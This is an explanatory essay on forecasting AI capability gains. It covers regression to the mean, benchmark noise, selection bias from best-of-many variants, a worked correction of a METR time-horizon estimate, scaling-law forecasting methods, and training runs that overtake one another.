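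Shrinkage did not change the players' ranking because they all kept the same share of their distance from the average. It can change a ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Efron and Morris also looked at toxoplasmosis rates in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest rate was 29% above expectation, but with a standard error of 30 points, so the method reduced that estimate to 3.5%. The runner-up was 21% above expectation with a standard error of only 4 points, and its estimate fell only to 19%. Similarly, a model that ranks first on the basis of 50 questions may, after shrinkage, fall below one with a slightly lower score on 5,000.

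Baseball forecasters do this routinely. Marcel, a deliberately simple system, weights a player's last three seasons by 5, 4 and 3, starting with the most recent. It then adds 1,200 plate appearances (turns at bat, including walks) of league-average performance and adjusts for age. *The 2004 Marcels* (TangoTiger, 2004) uses the example of Carlos Beltran, who had hit 24, 29 and 26 home runs in the previous three seasons, from earliest to latest. After weighting, he had 318 home runs in 7,938 plate appearances. Adding the league average of 34.4 home runs in 1,200 appearances lowered his expected rate from 4.0% to 3.9%.

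Marcel's forecast for Beltran kept 87% of his distance from the average because he had played so much. A player with three full seasons of 600 plate appearances each is pulled 14% of the way to the average, and one with half as many appearances is pulled 25%, according to a discussion on Tango on Baseball (2003). A newcomer with no major-league record gets the league average. TangoTiger describes Marcel as the minimum competence to expect from any forecaster, and a forecast of AI scores could reasonably be required to beat a similar baseline.

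### How noisy AI scores are

The noise in a benchmark score comes partly from the choice of questions and partly from randomness in the model's answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of a score on $n$ independent questions as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

where $x$ is the model's chance of answering a randomly drawn question correctly, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its answers to one question. If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two terms are 1/12 and 1/6. Asking every question four times would then halve the total variance, but even unlimited repetition could remove only two thirds of it. Only more questions can reduce the rest.

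The formula understates the noise when questions come in groups. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, a model that misreads a passage may get several answers wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard errors for DROP were three times as large.

The same test can be reliable for one group of models and nearly useless for another. HumanEval has 164 Python problems, so a score of 85% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If a group's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, noise accounts for about 31% of the variance and reliability is 0.69. If the standard deviation is 3 points, as it might be among the leading models, reliability is only 0.14. These figures somewhat understate reliability, because models that answer the same questions share some of the error that comes from the choice of questions.

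Rerunning a fixed benchmark doesn't reveal how much the choice of questions matters, because a model that happens to suit those questions will suit them again. To estimate this effect, we can split the questions randomly into halves and correlate the models' scores on them. If that correlation is $c$, the reliability of the full test is $2c/(1+c)$, so a correlation of 0.7 implies a reliability of 0.82. For measuring gains, though, it helps to keep the questions the same, because their shared difficulty partly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If two models' question scores are equally spread out and correlate at 0.5, Miller's formula implies that the variance of the difference is half what it would be with a separate set of questions for each model.

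Neither method detects a lucky training run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying the starting values in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between those runs also tended to vary more between the last few checkpoints of a single run ($R^2$ of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order). A developer can therefore roughly estimate the noise between training runs from the last checkpoints of one run, without training extra models.

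Heineman and colleagues divide the gap between the best and worst models by this checkpoint noise to get a signal-to-noise ratio, which also helps predict whether rankings of small models hold for larger ones. This ratio isn't the same as reliability, because luck alone would produce a gap of about four standard deviations among 25 equally good models. A ratio of 4 can therefore mean no real differences. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva MATH, the ratio was about 2 when they scored whether the final answer was right, and nearly 90 when they scored the probability the model gave to the correct text, measured in bits per byte. Small models almost never solve these problems, so their counts of right answers mostly reflected luck.

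Whether luck from the training seed should count as noise depends on the forecast. This luck is a real part of a released model's ability, so it will still be there if somebody tests the same model again. But the successor gets a new seed, so anyone forecasting the successor's score should shrink the earlier score toward the mean to remove the effect of luck.

### Reporting the best of many variants

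Developers often test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. If $N$ equally good versions have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the best score is too high by an average of $0.56\,\sigma_e$ for two versions, $1.54\,\sigma_e$ for ten and about $2\,\sigma_e$ for 27.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Chatbot Arena is a website that scores models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The researchers found that the site let some developers test privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

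They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 22 points too high.

Real variants differ in quality, so part of the top scorer's lead is likely to be real. The forecaster can estimate that part by shrinking the top score toward the variants' average. If ten variants average 1200, the best scores 1240, and reliability among them is 0.5, the best should score about 1220 on fresh votes. Outsiders usually can't make this correction because developers haven't disclosed the other variants' scores. Singh and colleagues simulated the total advantage from testing many variants, but they give conflicting figures of about 100 points for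 ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

Selection distorts a measured gain mainly when the amount of selection changes. If a developer publishes the best of 27 versions every time, the inflation roughly cancels. If it tested one version last year and 27 this year, it will appear to have gained about 22 points even if the underlying model is the same. If it goes back to testing one version the following year, it will appear to have lost those points.

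### Was Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon really 12 hours?

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, illustrates how much shrinkage can matter. METR's estimate for it, 12 hours with an interval of 5 to 66, was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier.

The interval reaches so high because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks and none of the tasks was longer than about 30 hours, so there was little evidence to rule out a very long horizon. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. Lee quotes Joel Becker of METR as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, which he remembered as about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

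Suppose a forecaster had expected 7 hours, which is roughly GPT-5.2's 6 hours plus two months of growth at the long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months. To combine this forecast with the measurement, the forecaster must also decide how far to trust the trend. Assume that 95% of new leading models land within a factor of 2 of the trend, here between 3.5 and 14 hours, and that the errors in the trend and the measurement are independent and normal on a logarithmic scale.

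The interval isn't symmetric even in logarithms: 12 is 2.4 times 5, but 66 is 5.5 times 12. A simple way to handle this is to give each side its own standard deviation. On the lower side it is $\ln(12/5)/1.96=0.45$, and on the upper side it is $\ln(66/12)/1.96=0.87$. The trend forecast is below 12 hours, so the lower side matters here. The trend's own standard deviation is $\ln 2/1.96=0.35$. The weight on the measurement is then

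$$w=\frac{0.35^2}{0.35^2+0.45^2}\approx 0.39$$

and the combined estimate is

$$7^{\,1-w}\times 12^{\,w}\approx 8.6\text{ hours}$$

with a 95% range of about 5 to 15 hours. Averaging the two sides of the interval into one standard deviation would have given 7.9 hours. That is a strange result, because the only reason for the lower estimate is that the model might have been *better* than 12 hours. Doing the same sum in plain hours would be worse still. The 66 would make the measurement look so imprecise that it got only 3% of the weight, and the answer would be 7.1 hours.

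The correction also affects whether this was a large gain. With a threshold of 1.5 times the previous horizon, going from 6 to 12 hours qualifies, but going from 6 to 8.6 doesn't. A fair comparison would shrink GPT-5.2's estimate as well. The correction also changes the next forecast, since one more doubling gives about 17 hours if the current horizon is 8.6 hours and 24 if it is 12.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because METR tested both models on mostly the same tasks. If those tasks overstated GPT-5.2's horizon, the trend forecast is too high as well. METR (2026) says in a note on the metric's limitations that sharing tasks makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the individual horizons.

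Most of METR's checks gave estimates below 12 hours. Using only unpublished tasks gave 7 hours 11 minutes. Forcing all models to share one slope, which predicted results on unseen tasks better than any alternative METR tried, gave a little over 8 hours. Correcting for errors in the task lengths gave 7 hours 38 minutes, though with great uncertainty. This last correction deals with regression to the mean. METR's longest tasks are probably shorter than their listed times, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated its length.

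These checks reuse the same attempts by the same model, so they aren't independent evidence for 8.6 hours. Other reasonable corrections raise horizons instead. METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The logarithmic scale is easier to defend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that difficulty for AI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. The Opus 4.6 example is well outside that range.

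### Regression to which mean?

The main objection to this correction is that someone has to choose which average to pull scores toward, and in AI the obvious choices are bad. The average of past models is far too low, because models keep improving. If a developer has found a better method, its new model may not belong in the same group as the old ones.

The rising average is the easier problem. Instead of a fixed mean, the forecaster can use the mean expected in each period:

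$$\text{expected later score}=\text{later mean}+r\,(\text{earlier score}-\text{earlier mean})$$

Suppose the average rises from 50 to 65, and $r$ is 0.8. A system that scored 80 should next score about 89. Using the old average for both periods would give 74, a forecast that one of the best systems will get worse while the field improves. The Opus 4.6 calculation avoids this mistake by shrinking towards a trend, but its result depends on getting the trend right.

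FanGraphs' *Behind the Monkey* argues that different baseball players regress to different means. It says the league average works well enough for most players, but that Albert Pujols, then one of the best hitters in the game, should regress towards his own record. Pujols had built that record over several earlier seasons. But a forecaster who puts a system in a special group because of one surprising score is assuming that the score wasn't luck. Forecasters should choose the group using facts known before the test, such as the training method or the amount of computing power.

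A new method by itself is weak evidence that the old trend no longer applies. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had a time horizon of about 40 minutes. Doubling every six and a half months from GPT-4's 4 minutes would have given about 38 minutes by o1's release. So o1 was almost exactly on the trend, but this match is weaker evidence than it seems because METR estimated the trend from a period that included o1.

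When the right group is uncertain, a forecaster can reduce the shrinkage by widening the range around the trend in which new models might land. Widening it from a factor of 2 to a factor of 3 raises the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 8.6 to 9.7 hours, and a factor of 5 raises it to 10.6. A forecaster can also limit how far shrinkage moves any one score. Efron and Morris tried this on the baseball data. A loose limit changed the forecast for Clemente from .290 to .334, much closer to the .346 he achieved, and reduced the total squared error from 5.0 to 4.5. A tighter limit brought his forecast closer still, to .351, but raised the total to 5.8 because it also reduced the correction for players who had just been lucky.

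More testing helps whichever group is right. If a second, independent and equally precise set of tasks had also given 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the combined estimate would have risen from 8.6 to 9.4 hours, even with the original factor of 2.

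## Whether a task's last gain predicts its next one

Developers often train one model in several sizes and publish each size's scores on dozens of tasks. Anyone can use these scores to check whether the tasks that improved most from the small model to the medium one also improved most from the medium one to the large one. In 2022, a member of the forum LessWrong did this in the post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, using three of the leading models of the day, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. Most of the tasks came from BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of language tasks, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in subjects such as law and chemistry.

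| Successive models compared | Correlation between a task's two gains |
|---|---|
| Gopher: a small model, 7 billion parameters, 280 billion | About 0, on both BIG-bench and MMLU |
| A smaller Gopher, the largest Gopher, Chinchilla | About 0 |
| PaLM: 8 billion, 62 billion, 540 billion | Close to 0 ($R^2$ of 0.04) |
| Gopher models of 7 billion parameters or fewer | Negative |

An $R^2$ of 0.04 means the first gain accounted for 4% of the variance in the second, a correlation of either 0.2 or −0.2.

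The author had expected either a positive correlation, because some tasks stay easier than others, or a negative one, because of noise. The two effects could cancel, but it seemed unlikely that they would every time. The author compared the result to the growth of company profits.

### Noise, and how many observations there were

The cancellation is less of a coincidence than it looks. In the formula for gain persistence, the correlation is between −0.25 and 0.25 whenever the variance of the tasks' growth rates is between 0.4 and 2 times the variance of the errors. One of the comparisons covered 62 tasks, and with 62 independent tasks the 95% margin of error on a correlation near zero is about ±0.25. Any ratio in that fivefold range could therefore easily have produced a correlation indistinguishable from zero. The comparisons also shared models and tasks, so their agreement is less surprising.

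Several replies blamed noisy scores for the lack of correlation. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The author answered that noise alone should make the correlation negative, and supported this with a simulation of 60 tasks. This is correct, but as another commenter pointed out, if the scores are noisy and the correlation is still zero, there must be enough signal to offset the noise. If each task improves steadily and the standard error is 5 points, the tasks' true growth rates would need a standard deviation of about 5 points too. The result is therefore some evidence that tasks differ in how fast they improve.

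A commenter, Gwern, objected that comparing one pair of models gives only one observation, however many tasks they are tested on. Splitting the tasks into single questions would make the sample enormous without adding information about how models improve. The author replied that the division into tasks isn't arbitrary, because questions within a task are much more alike than questions from different tasks. That reasonably justifies the division, but it doesn't show that the tasks are independent.

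How much this matters depends on which tasks move together. Equal improvement on every task doesn't affect the correlation across tasks, but improvement in clusters does. For example, if one model's training data contains more science, its scores on all the science subjects will rise together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports correlations between BIG-bench-style tasks that range from 0.11 to 0.93, with an average of 0.64, so some pairs are nearly the same test. However, Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, which suggests that clustering by category is modest. If 62 tasks carried as much information as 15 independent ones, the margin of error would be about ±0.5.

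Calling this "one observation" understates the evidence on whether gains persisted between these particular models, but it is about right for predicting whether they will persist between the next ones, since that depends on what the developer changes.

### Floors, ceilings and the log-odds re-analysis

On MMLU's four-option questions, the Gopher models with 7 billion parameters or fewer scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their small gains were therefore mostly luck, which explains the negative correlation among those gains and means that the first gain in the main Gopher comparison contained little information. Scores were also hard to predict, so the problem was not specific to gains. One commenter tried to predict the largest model's MMLU scores from those of three smaller models and accounted for only 8% of the variance.

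The difference in log-odds between the Gopher models with 400 million and 7 billion parameters was highly significant, which shows that the larger model was better on average. But the correlation between a task's last gain and its next one depends on how much the gains varied between tasks, and this result doesn't show that the variation was larger than the noise.

Many people suggested using log-odds instead of percentages. With log-odds, Gopher's results on both benchmarks still showed no correlation between a task's last gain and its next one, even after subtracting 14 points from every MMLU score to allow for guessing. The highest score of any model on any MMLU task was 96%, and few scores were above 90%, so ceilings could have had little effect on the percentage results.

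The re-analysis was less conclusive about the effect of floors. The author subtracted 14 points because that was the lowest score in the data, but the guessing rate was 25%, so a model that knew nothing would still appear to have an ability of 11%. Log-odds are also noisier near the guessing rate. After the subtraction, the standard error on a 100-question task is about 0.44 log-odds for a model that is guessing and about 0.22 for a model with a raw score of 50%.

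PaLM's results were slightly different. One commenter thought that its successive gains were positively correlated, especially in log-odds. Another rescaled PaLM's scores on a set of language-understanding tasks to run from about 13% to 95%, and found a bit more predictive power, though still confusingly little. The difference in step size matters here, because the PaLM sizes were only eight or nine times apart, whereas the last step for Gopher was a factor of 40.

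### Steady progress that looks unsteady

Suppose a task's log-odds rise by exactly 2 with every generation of models, starting from −4:

| Generation | Log-odds | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2% | |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 38 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 38 |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 10 |

Progress here is perfectly regular, but the score follows an S-curve, so repeating the last gain forecasts it badly. After the second generation, this method predicts 22% for the third, which scores 50%. After the fourth, it predicts 126% for the fifth.

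Suppose a benchmark contains many such tasks, each at a different point on the same curve. Three tasks that start at 2%, 12% and 50% gain 10 then 38 points, 38 then 38, and 38 then 10. The correlation between first and second gains is −0.5, even without noise. Adding one harder task, which goes from 0.2% to 2% to 12%, and one easier task, which goes from 88% to 98% to 99.8%, changes the correlation to about +0.28. When gains are measured in percentage points, their persistence therefore depends heavily on how many nearly impossible and nearly solved tasks the benchmark includes.

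A longer argument in the replies was that a model is either floundering on a task, learning it quickly, or finished with it, and that gains persist only if the middle model is in the learning stage. If most tasks go from floundering to finished within a hundredfold increase in model size, models that differ 40-fold in size will usually skip most of the learning stage, and the correlation will be near zero. The argument implies that gains should persist more between models closer in size, a prediction that could have failed.

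*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) had already run a similar test on single questions, using small models, including ones named Mini, Medium and Large. A question's gain from Mini to Medium had zero correlation with its gain from Medium to Large. But a question that goes from always wrong to always right at the first step cannot improve at the second, so the researchers also grouped questions by the Medium model's accuracy. Within these groups, the correlation was positive in all ten, between 0.03 and 0.33. With three models closer in size, it was higher in every group, between 0.07 and 0.40.

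This is the best evidence that headroom was obscuring some real tendency for large gains to follow large gains. Noise is unlikely to have produced the correlation. Among questions with the same measured accuracy for the Medium model, those on which the smaller model did well are probably a little easier than that accuracy suggests, so the larger model should do well on them too. They would then show a small last gain and a larger next one, making the correlation within each group negative. Still, a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variance, so even in the best group the last gain predicted the next one only weakly.

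S-curves can't fully explain the 2022 result. On a log-odds scale, steady progress is a straight line rather than an S-curve, yet the correlation between Gopher's successive gains was still zero. Noise could be offsetting real differences between tasks, or progress on a task may not be steady even on that scale, but two gains per task are too few to tell which.

What the example does show is that the present score can be more useful than the last gain. If a task's log-odds are now $x$ and will rise by $\Delta$, the gain in points is

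$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+\Delta)}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

which is largest when $x=-\Delta/2$. For a rise of 2, the ideal candidate is a task at 27%, which would gain 46 points and reach 73%. A forecaster looking for large gains in points should therefore start with tasks that models can do some of the time but not most of the time, and then ask how quickly each one's log-odds are likely to rise. Estimating that rate takes more than two models.

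### Curves fitted to many models

Owen (2024) fitted S-curves to the scores of public models from different developers, using training compute as the predictor. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The fits are often loose. When *Quantifying construct validity* fitted the same kind of curve to 19 tasks, using model size as the predictor, $R^2$ ranged from 0.12 on Web of Lies, a logic puzzle, to 0.52 on Ruin Names.

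Part of the trouble is that some developers get much more out of the same compute than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with this by measuring ability directly. They took the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and condensed them into three numbers per model, each a weighted combination of the benchmark scores. The three numbers captured about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. Writing $S_m$ for model $m$'s three numbers, they then fitted each harder task with

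$$\text{log-odds}(\text{score}_m)\approx\beta\cdot S_m+\alpha$$

where $\beta$ says how much each ability matters for the task and $\alpha$ how easy the task is. Within a family, $S_m$ rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in the slope and starting point of that line, but all of them shared the same $\beta$ and $\alpha$.

In the standard test, Ruan and colleagues fitted these curves to the 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model from Meta, and predicted the scores of the other 30. The tasks included some, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, on which earlier researchers had reported abrupt and unpredictable improvement. Their predictions were much more accurate than predictions based on compute. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of multi-step work from models that scored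 more than 10% lower. Most convincingly, predictions from the formulas they published in May 2024 held up well that September, when they checked them against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

These forecasts are conditional, however. To predict how a new model will do on a hard task, a forecaster needs its scores on the standard benchmarks, which don't exist until it has been trained. Before then, the forecaster has to predict $S_m$ from planned compute and the family's past efficiency, and a developer with a new method may have no relevant past results. For each of 27 models, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used only older models and one, five or ten of the new model's scores to predict the rest. A few scores from the new model improved the predictions more than additional older models did. This is useful for an evaluator with a new release and a limited budget,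 but much less useful for forecasting next year's gains.

### How many tasks follow a curve at all

Ruan and colleagues chose their tasks partly because the tasks were famous examples. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that 18 (39%) improved smoothly as pretraining loss fell. On the other tasks, scores got worse, went up and down, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up.

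The 39% reported by Lourie and colleagues includes only tasks on which performance follows a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A task that stays flat and then rises sharply fails this test, even if an S-curve fits it well in hindsight. Counting it as a failure is reasonable, because a forecaster can't predict the rise by extrapolating from the flat part. The 39% is therefore an estimate of how many tasks in that study a simple method could have forecast, and the share with some regular shape could be higher.

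Some failures also came from the measurements. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar, but it showed a trend in another study with a wider range of losses. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study and improved steadily in the other, which used the same training text but differed in details such as the number of answer options.

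The text used to measure loss mattered too. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a mixture that contains much more code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on web text, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when it was measured on code. A likely reason is that the extra code in RedPajama lowers its models' loss on code without making them better at conversation.

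The later *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. It builds on research which found that models with the same pretraining loss and training data have the same capabilities, even if their size and architecture differ. It also shows how poor tuning can hide a trend. When the researchers varied training settings for models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they could not recover a reliable scaling law for loss with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, but they could with 256. Larger models were much less sensitive to their settings, so some of the apparent gain from a small model to a medium one may come from bad settings for the small one, and there is no reason for that part to repeat.

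### Forecasting from below the floor

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information out of models that score near zero: make the test easier by a controlled amount. One version shows the model the opening part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some of its words masked. A third lets a stronger model, which has seen the solution, influence each word of the answer. If $C$ is the logarithm of compute or model size and $H$ is the amount of help, the score is roughly

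$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)}}$$

with an adjustable floor and ceiling. Small models get plenty of questions right with enough help, so a forecaster can estimate the constants from them and then set $H$ to zero for the large model.

Across the model families and benchmarks in the main comparison, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. For example, the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family score almost nothing on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. An ordinary S-curve fitted to their scores predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

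That comparison favours hints, because van Adrichem and colleagues left out cases in which every model already scored above zero, where ordinary curves would presumably do better. The method also needs worked solutions, and it is sensitive to luck in training. On one series of models, the average error of the third version was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged over all available seeds and 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each size.

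If the forecaster knows the earlier score exactly, an error of 4.3 points in the later score is also an error of 4.3 points in the gain. A forecast with that error is accurate enough to distinguish a task that will gain 30 points from one that will gain 5, but it is not much help in ranking tasks whose gains will all be between 5 and 10.

### Forecasting from a run's own history

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs to predict task scores, instead of choosing a curve to fit. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted scores on 66 tasks for the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves based on loss. About 90% of the improvement remained when the network was given only the run's past scores on the task being predicted.

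This result is compatible with the 2022 finding, even though the network needed little besides a task's own history. The network was given a series of checkpoints from one run, with the same data and seed, whereas the 2022 analysis had three models per task, often far apart in size. More importantly, Hu and colleagues measured errors in the score, and a forecaster can predict scores well from level persistence alone. The S-curves were given the run's true loss at every later checkpoint but none of its scores on the task. Adding the run's score after 20% of training might have removed much of their error. Comparing the network with a forecast of no further change would show how much it had learned about gains.

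The benefit also varied between tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage, past scores alone cut the average error from 4.0 points to 0.9. On BoolQ, they cut it only from 6.5 to 5.7.

### Curves that move

All these methods assume that the curve will stay where it is. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested this on thousands of open models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve meant to have 98% of models below it at any level of pretraining compute, then checked whether 98% of the next quarter's models also fell below it. On four benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning, the share was within 2 percentage points of the target. This is a loose standard, because only 2% of models were meant to be above the curve, and a 2-point error could double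 that share. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curves missed their target by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring higher than their predecessors without using more pretraining compute, so a forecaster who relied on the old curve of scores against compute would have underestimated the gains. Further training also raised mathematics scores far above those of base models, whereas on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, base models were already close to the limit.

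## Training runs whose rankings change with more compute

Current scores are a good guide to which of many training runs a developer should continue, as long as later gains don't reorder the runs. One run overtakes another when its later gain exceeds the other's by more than the gap between their current scores. So even a forecaster who only cares which run will score highest needs to know something about later gains.

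### Successive halving

Successive halving is a simple way to share out a computing budget among competing runs. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied it to hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training. An example is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the model. The method has four steps:

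1. Divide the budget equally between rounds. Sixteen runs need four rounds, because it takes four halvings to get from 16 to 1.
2. Split the round's budget equally among the remaining runs, and train them.
3. Score these runs and drop the worse half.
4. Repeat until one run is left.

With 16 runs and a budget of 6,400 units of compute, the rounds look like this:

| Round | Runs | Extra compute per run | Total so far per run |
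|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 8 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 700 |
| 4 | 2 | 800 | 1,500 |

The two finalists get almost four times the 400 units that an equal split would have given each run. When Jamieson and Talwalkar chose among 100 settings for a classifier, successive halving reached the same low error more than ten times faster than an equal split.

The method's drawback is that it drops half the runs after 100 units, less than 7% of the training that the finalists get, on the assumption that a run's rank at that point resembles its final rank. Jamieson and Talwalkar give a condition that guarantees the better of any two runs is already ahead. Each run's current loss must differ from its final loss by less than half the gap between the two final losses. For example, if the final losses differ by 0.10 and each run is less than 0.05 from its final loss, the better run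 must be ahead. But a curve can keep falling very slowly for a very long time, so nobody knows how far a run is from its final loss, and a developer can never rule out a run for certain.

An early ranking of language model training runs can hold even when the runs are far from their final loss, as long as they all have about the same amount left to gain. The ranking can change if a run with a poor early score still has an unusually large gain to come. Successive halving is likely to drop such a run in the first round, so it's a bad method for finding the runs that will gain most.

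Rankings can also fluctuate even when no run starts slowly. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) tracks competing settings for DPO, a method that trains models on people's preferences between answers. Several early rankings kept fluctuating even after they became informative. The researchers therefore use early scores to decide which settings get more training, and don't recommend a single point for stopping the rest.

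### How a slow starter overtakes

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the progress of a reinforcement-learning run with an S-curve. After $C$ units of compute, the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) on held-out problems is

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ the ceiling. The midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ is the steepness.

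Suppose two runs both start at zero with a steepness of 1. The fast starter has a ceiling of 0.5 and a midpoint of 1,000. The slow starter has a ceiling of 0.7 and a midpoint of 5,000.

| Compute | Fast starter | Slow starter |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 9,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

At 1,000 units, the fast starter has the higher score and is improving faster. The last doubling of compute added 0.08 to its pass rate and 0.05 to the slow starter's. A forecaster who ranked the runs by either score or recent gain would therefore wrongly favor the fast starter. Its lead grows until about 1,430 units, but between 1,000 and 100,000 units the slow starter gains 0.55, more than twice as much as the fast starter.

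A developer who knew about the crossing could wait until just after 9,000 units before dropping any runs. With 16 runs, successive halving would then use about 576,000 units, still only about a quarter of the compute needed to train all 16 as far as the finalists.

The crossing point is very sensitive to the ceilings, however. For two curves of this kind with ceilings $A_1$ and $A_2$ and midpoints $M_1$ and $M_2$, it is

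$$C^*=\frac{A_1M_2-A_2M_1}{A_2-A_1}$$

If the slow starter's ceiling were 0.54 instead of 0.70, the crossing would move from 9,000 to 49,000 units. With a ceiling of 0.52, it would move to 99,000. Khatri and colleagues trained the same recipe three times and concluded that estimated ceilings have an error of about 0.02. Forecasts of a crossing are therefore nearly useless when the ceilings are this close, though choosing the wrong run also loses less performance.

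The point where two runs' scores cross doesn't depend on the scale used for the score, though the size of a gain does. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) points out that two runs with equal success rates also have equal log-odds. The crossing point does depend on how the developer counts compute. If one method takes more time per training step, the runs cross at a different point when compute is measured in hours than when it is measured in steps.

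### Why some runs start slowly

Khatri and colleagues found that allowing a model to write answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its estimated ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. The midpoint of the fitted curve moved from about 2,500 to about 11,300 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). With these values and the fitted steepnesses, the two curves cross at about 28,000 GPU-hours if both runs start at a pass rate of 0.4, and at about 50,000 if they start at zero. Larger batches, meaning more answers per training step, also made runs slower at first and better later.

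The rule for giving rewards can have a similar effect. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) considers tasks made up of several decisions. In its simplest case, with ten decisions, rewarding a model for getting at least eight right instead of all ten makes accuracy rise 36 times as fast at the start. But final accuracy is lower, because training keeps rewarding attempts that contain mistakes.

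A common cause of ranking changes in pretraining is the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of a run. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains that a training method that tolerates a high learning rate may lead for most of a run, then be overtaken by one that benefits more from the late reduction. A checkpoint halfway through a long run is therefore not a fair substitute for a finished run of half the length. The late reduction doesn't always change rankings, however. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) compared different lengths of warmup, the period at the start when the learning rate rises, and found that the reduction mostly preserved their order in a 100-million-parameter model. Where the order did change, the change favoured a longer warmup.

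Most slow runs do not have a higher ceiling than faster ones, so a slow start is not in itself a good sign. When Khatri and colleagues changed one part of their final recipe at a time, nearly all the variants had about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. If two runs have the same start, ceiling and steepness, the one with the earlier midpoint stays ahead however long the developer trains them.

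### Extrapolating learning curves

A developer can try to avoid discarding runs that start slowly by ranking runs on their predicted final scores. The usual method is to fit a formula with three or four constants to the curve so far and extend it to the end of the run. A newer method uses a small neural network trained on huge numbers of simulated curves to predict how a curve will continue. *ICICLE* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) presents a network of this kind whose simulated training curves included heavy noise and runs that diverge. Its forecasts help decide which paused run should get the next share of the budget, so a developer doesn't have to discard any run permanently.

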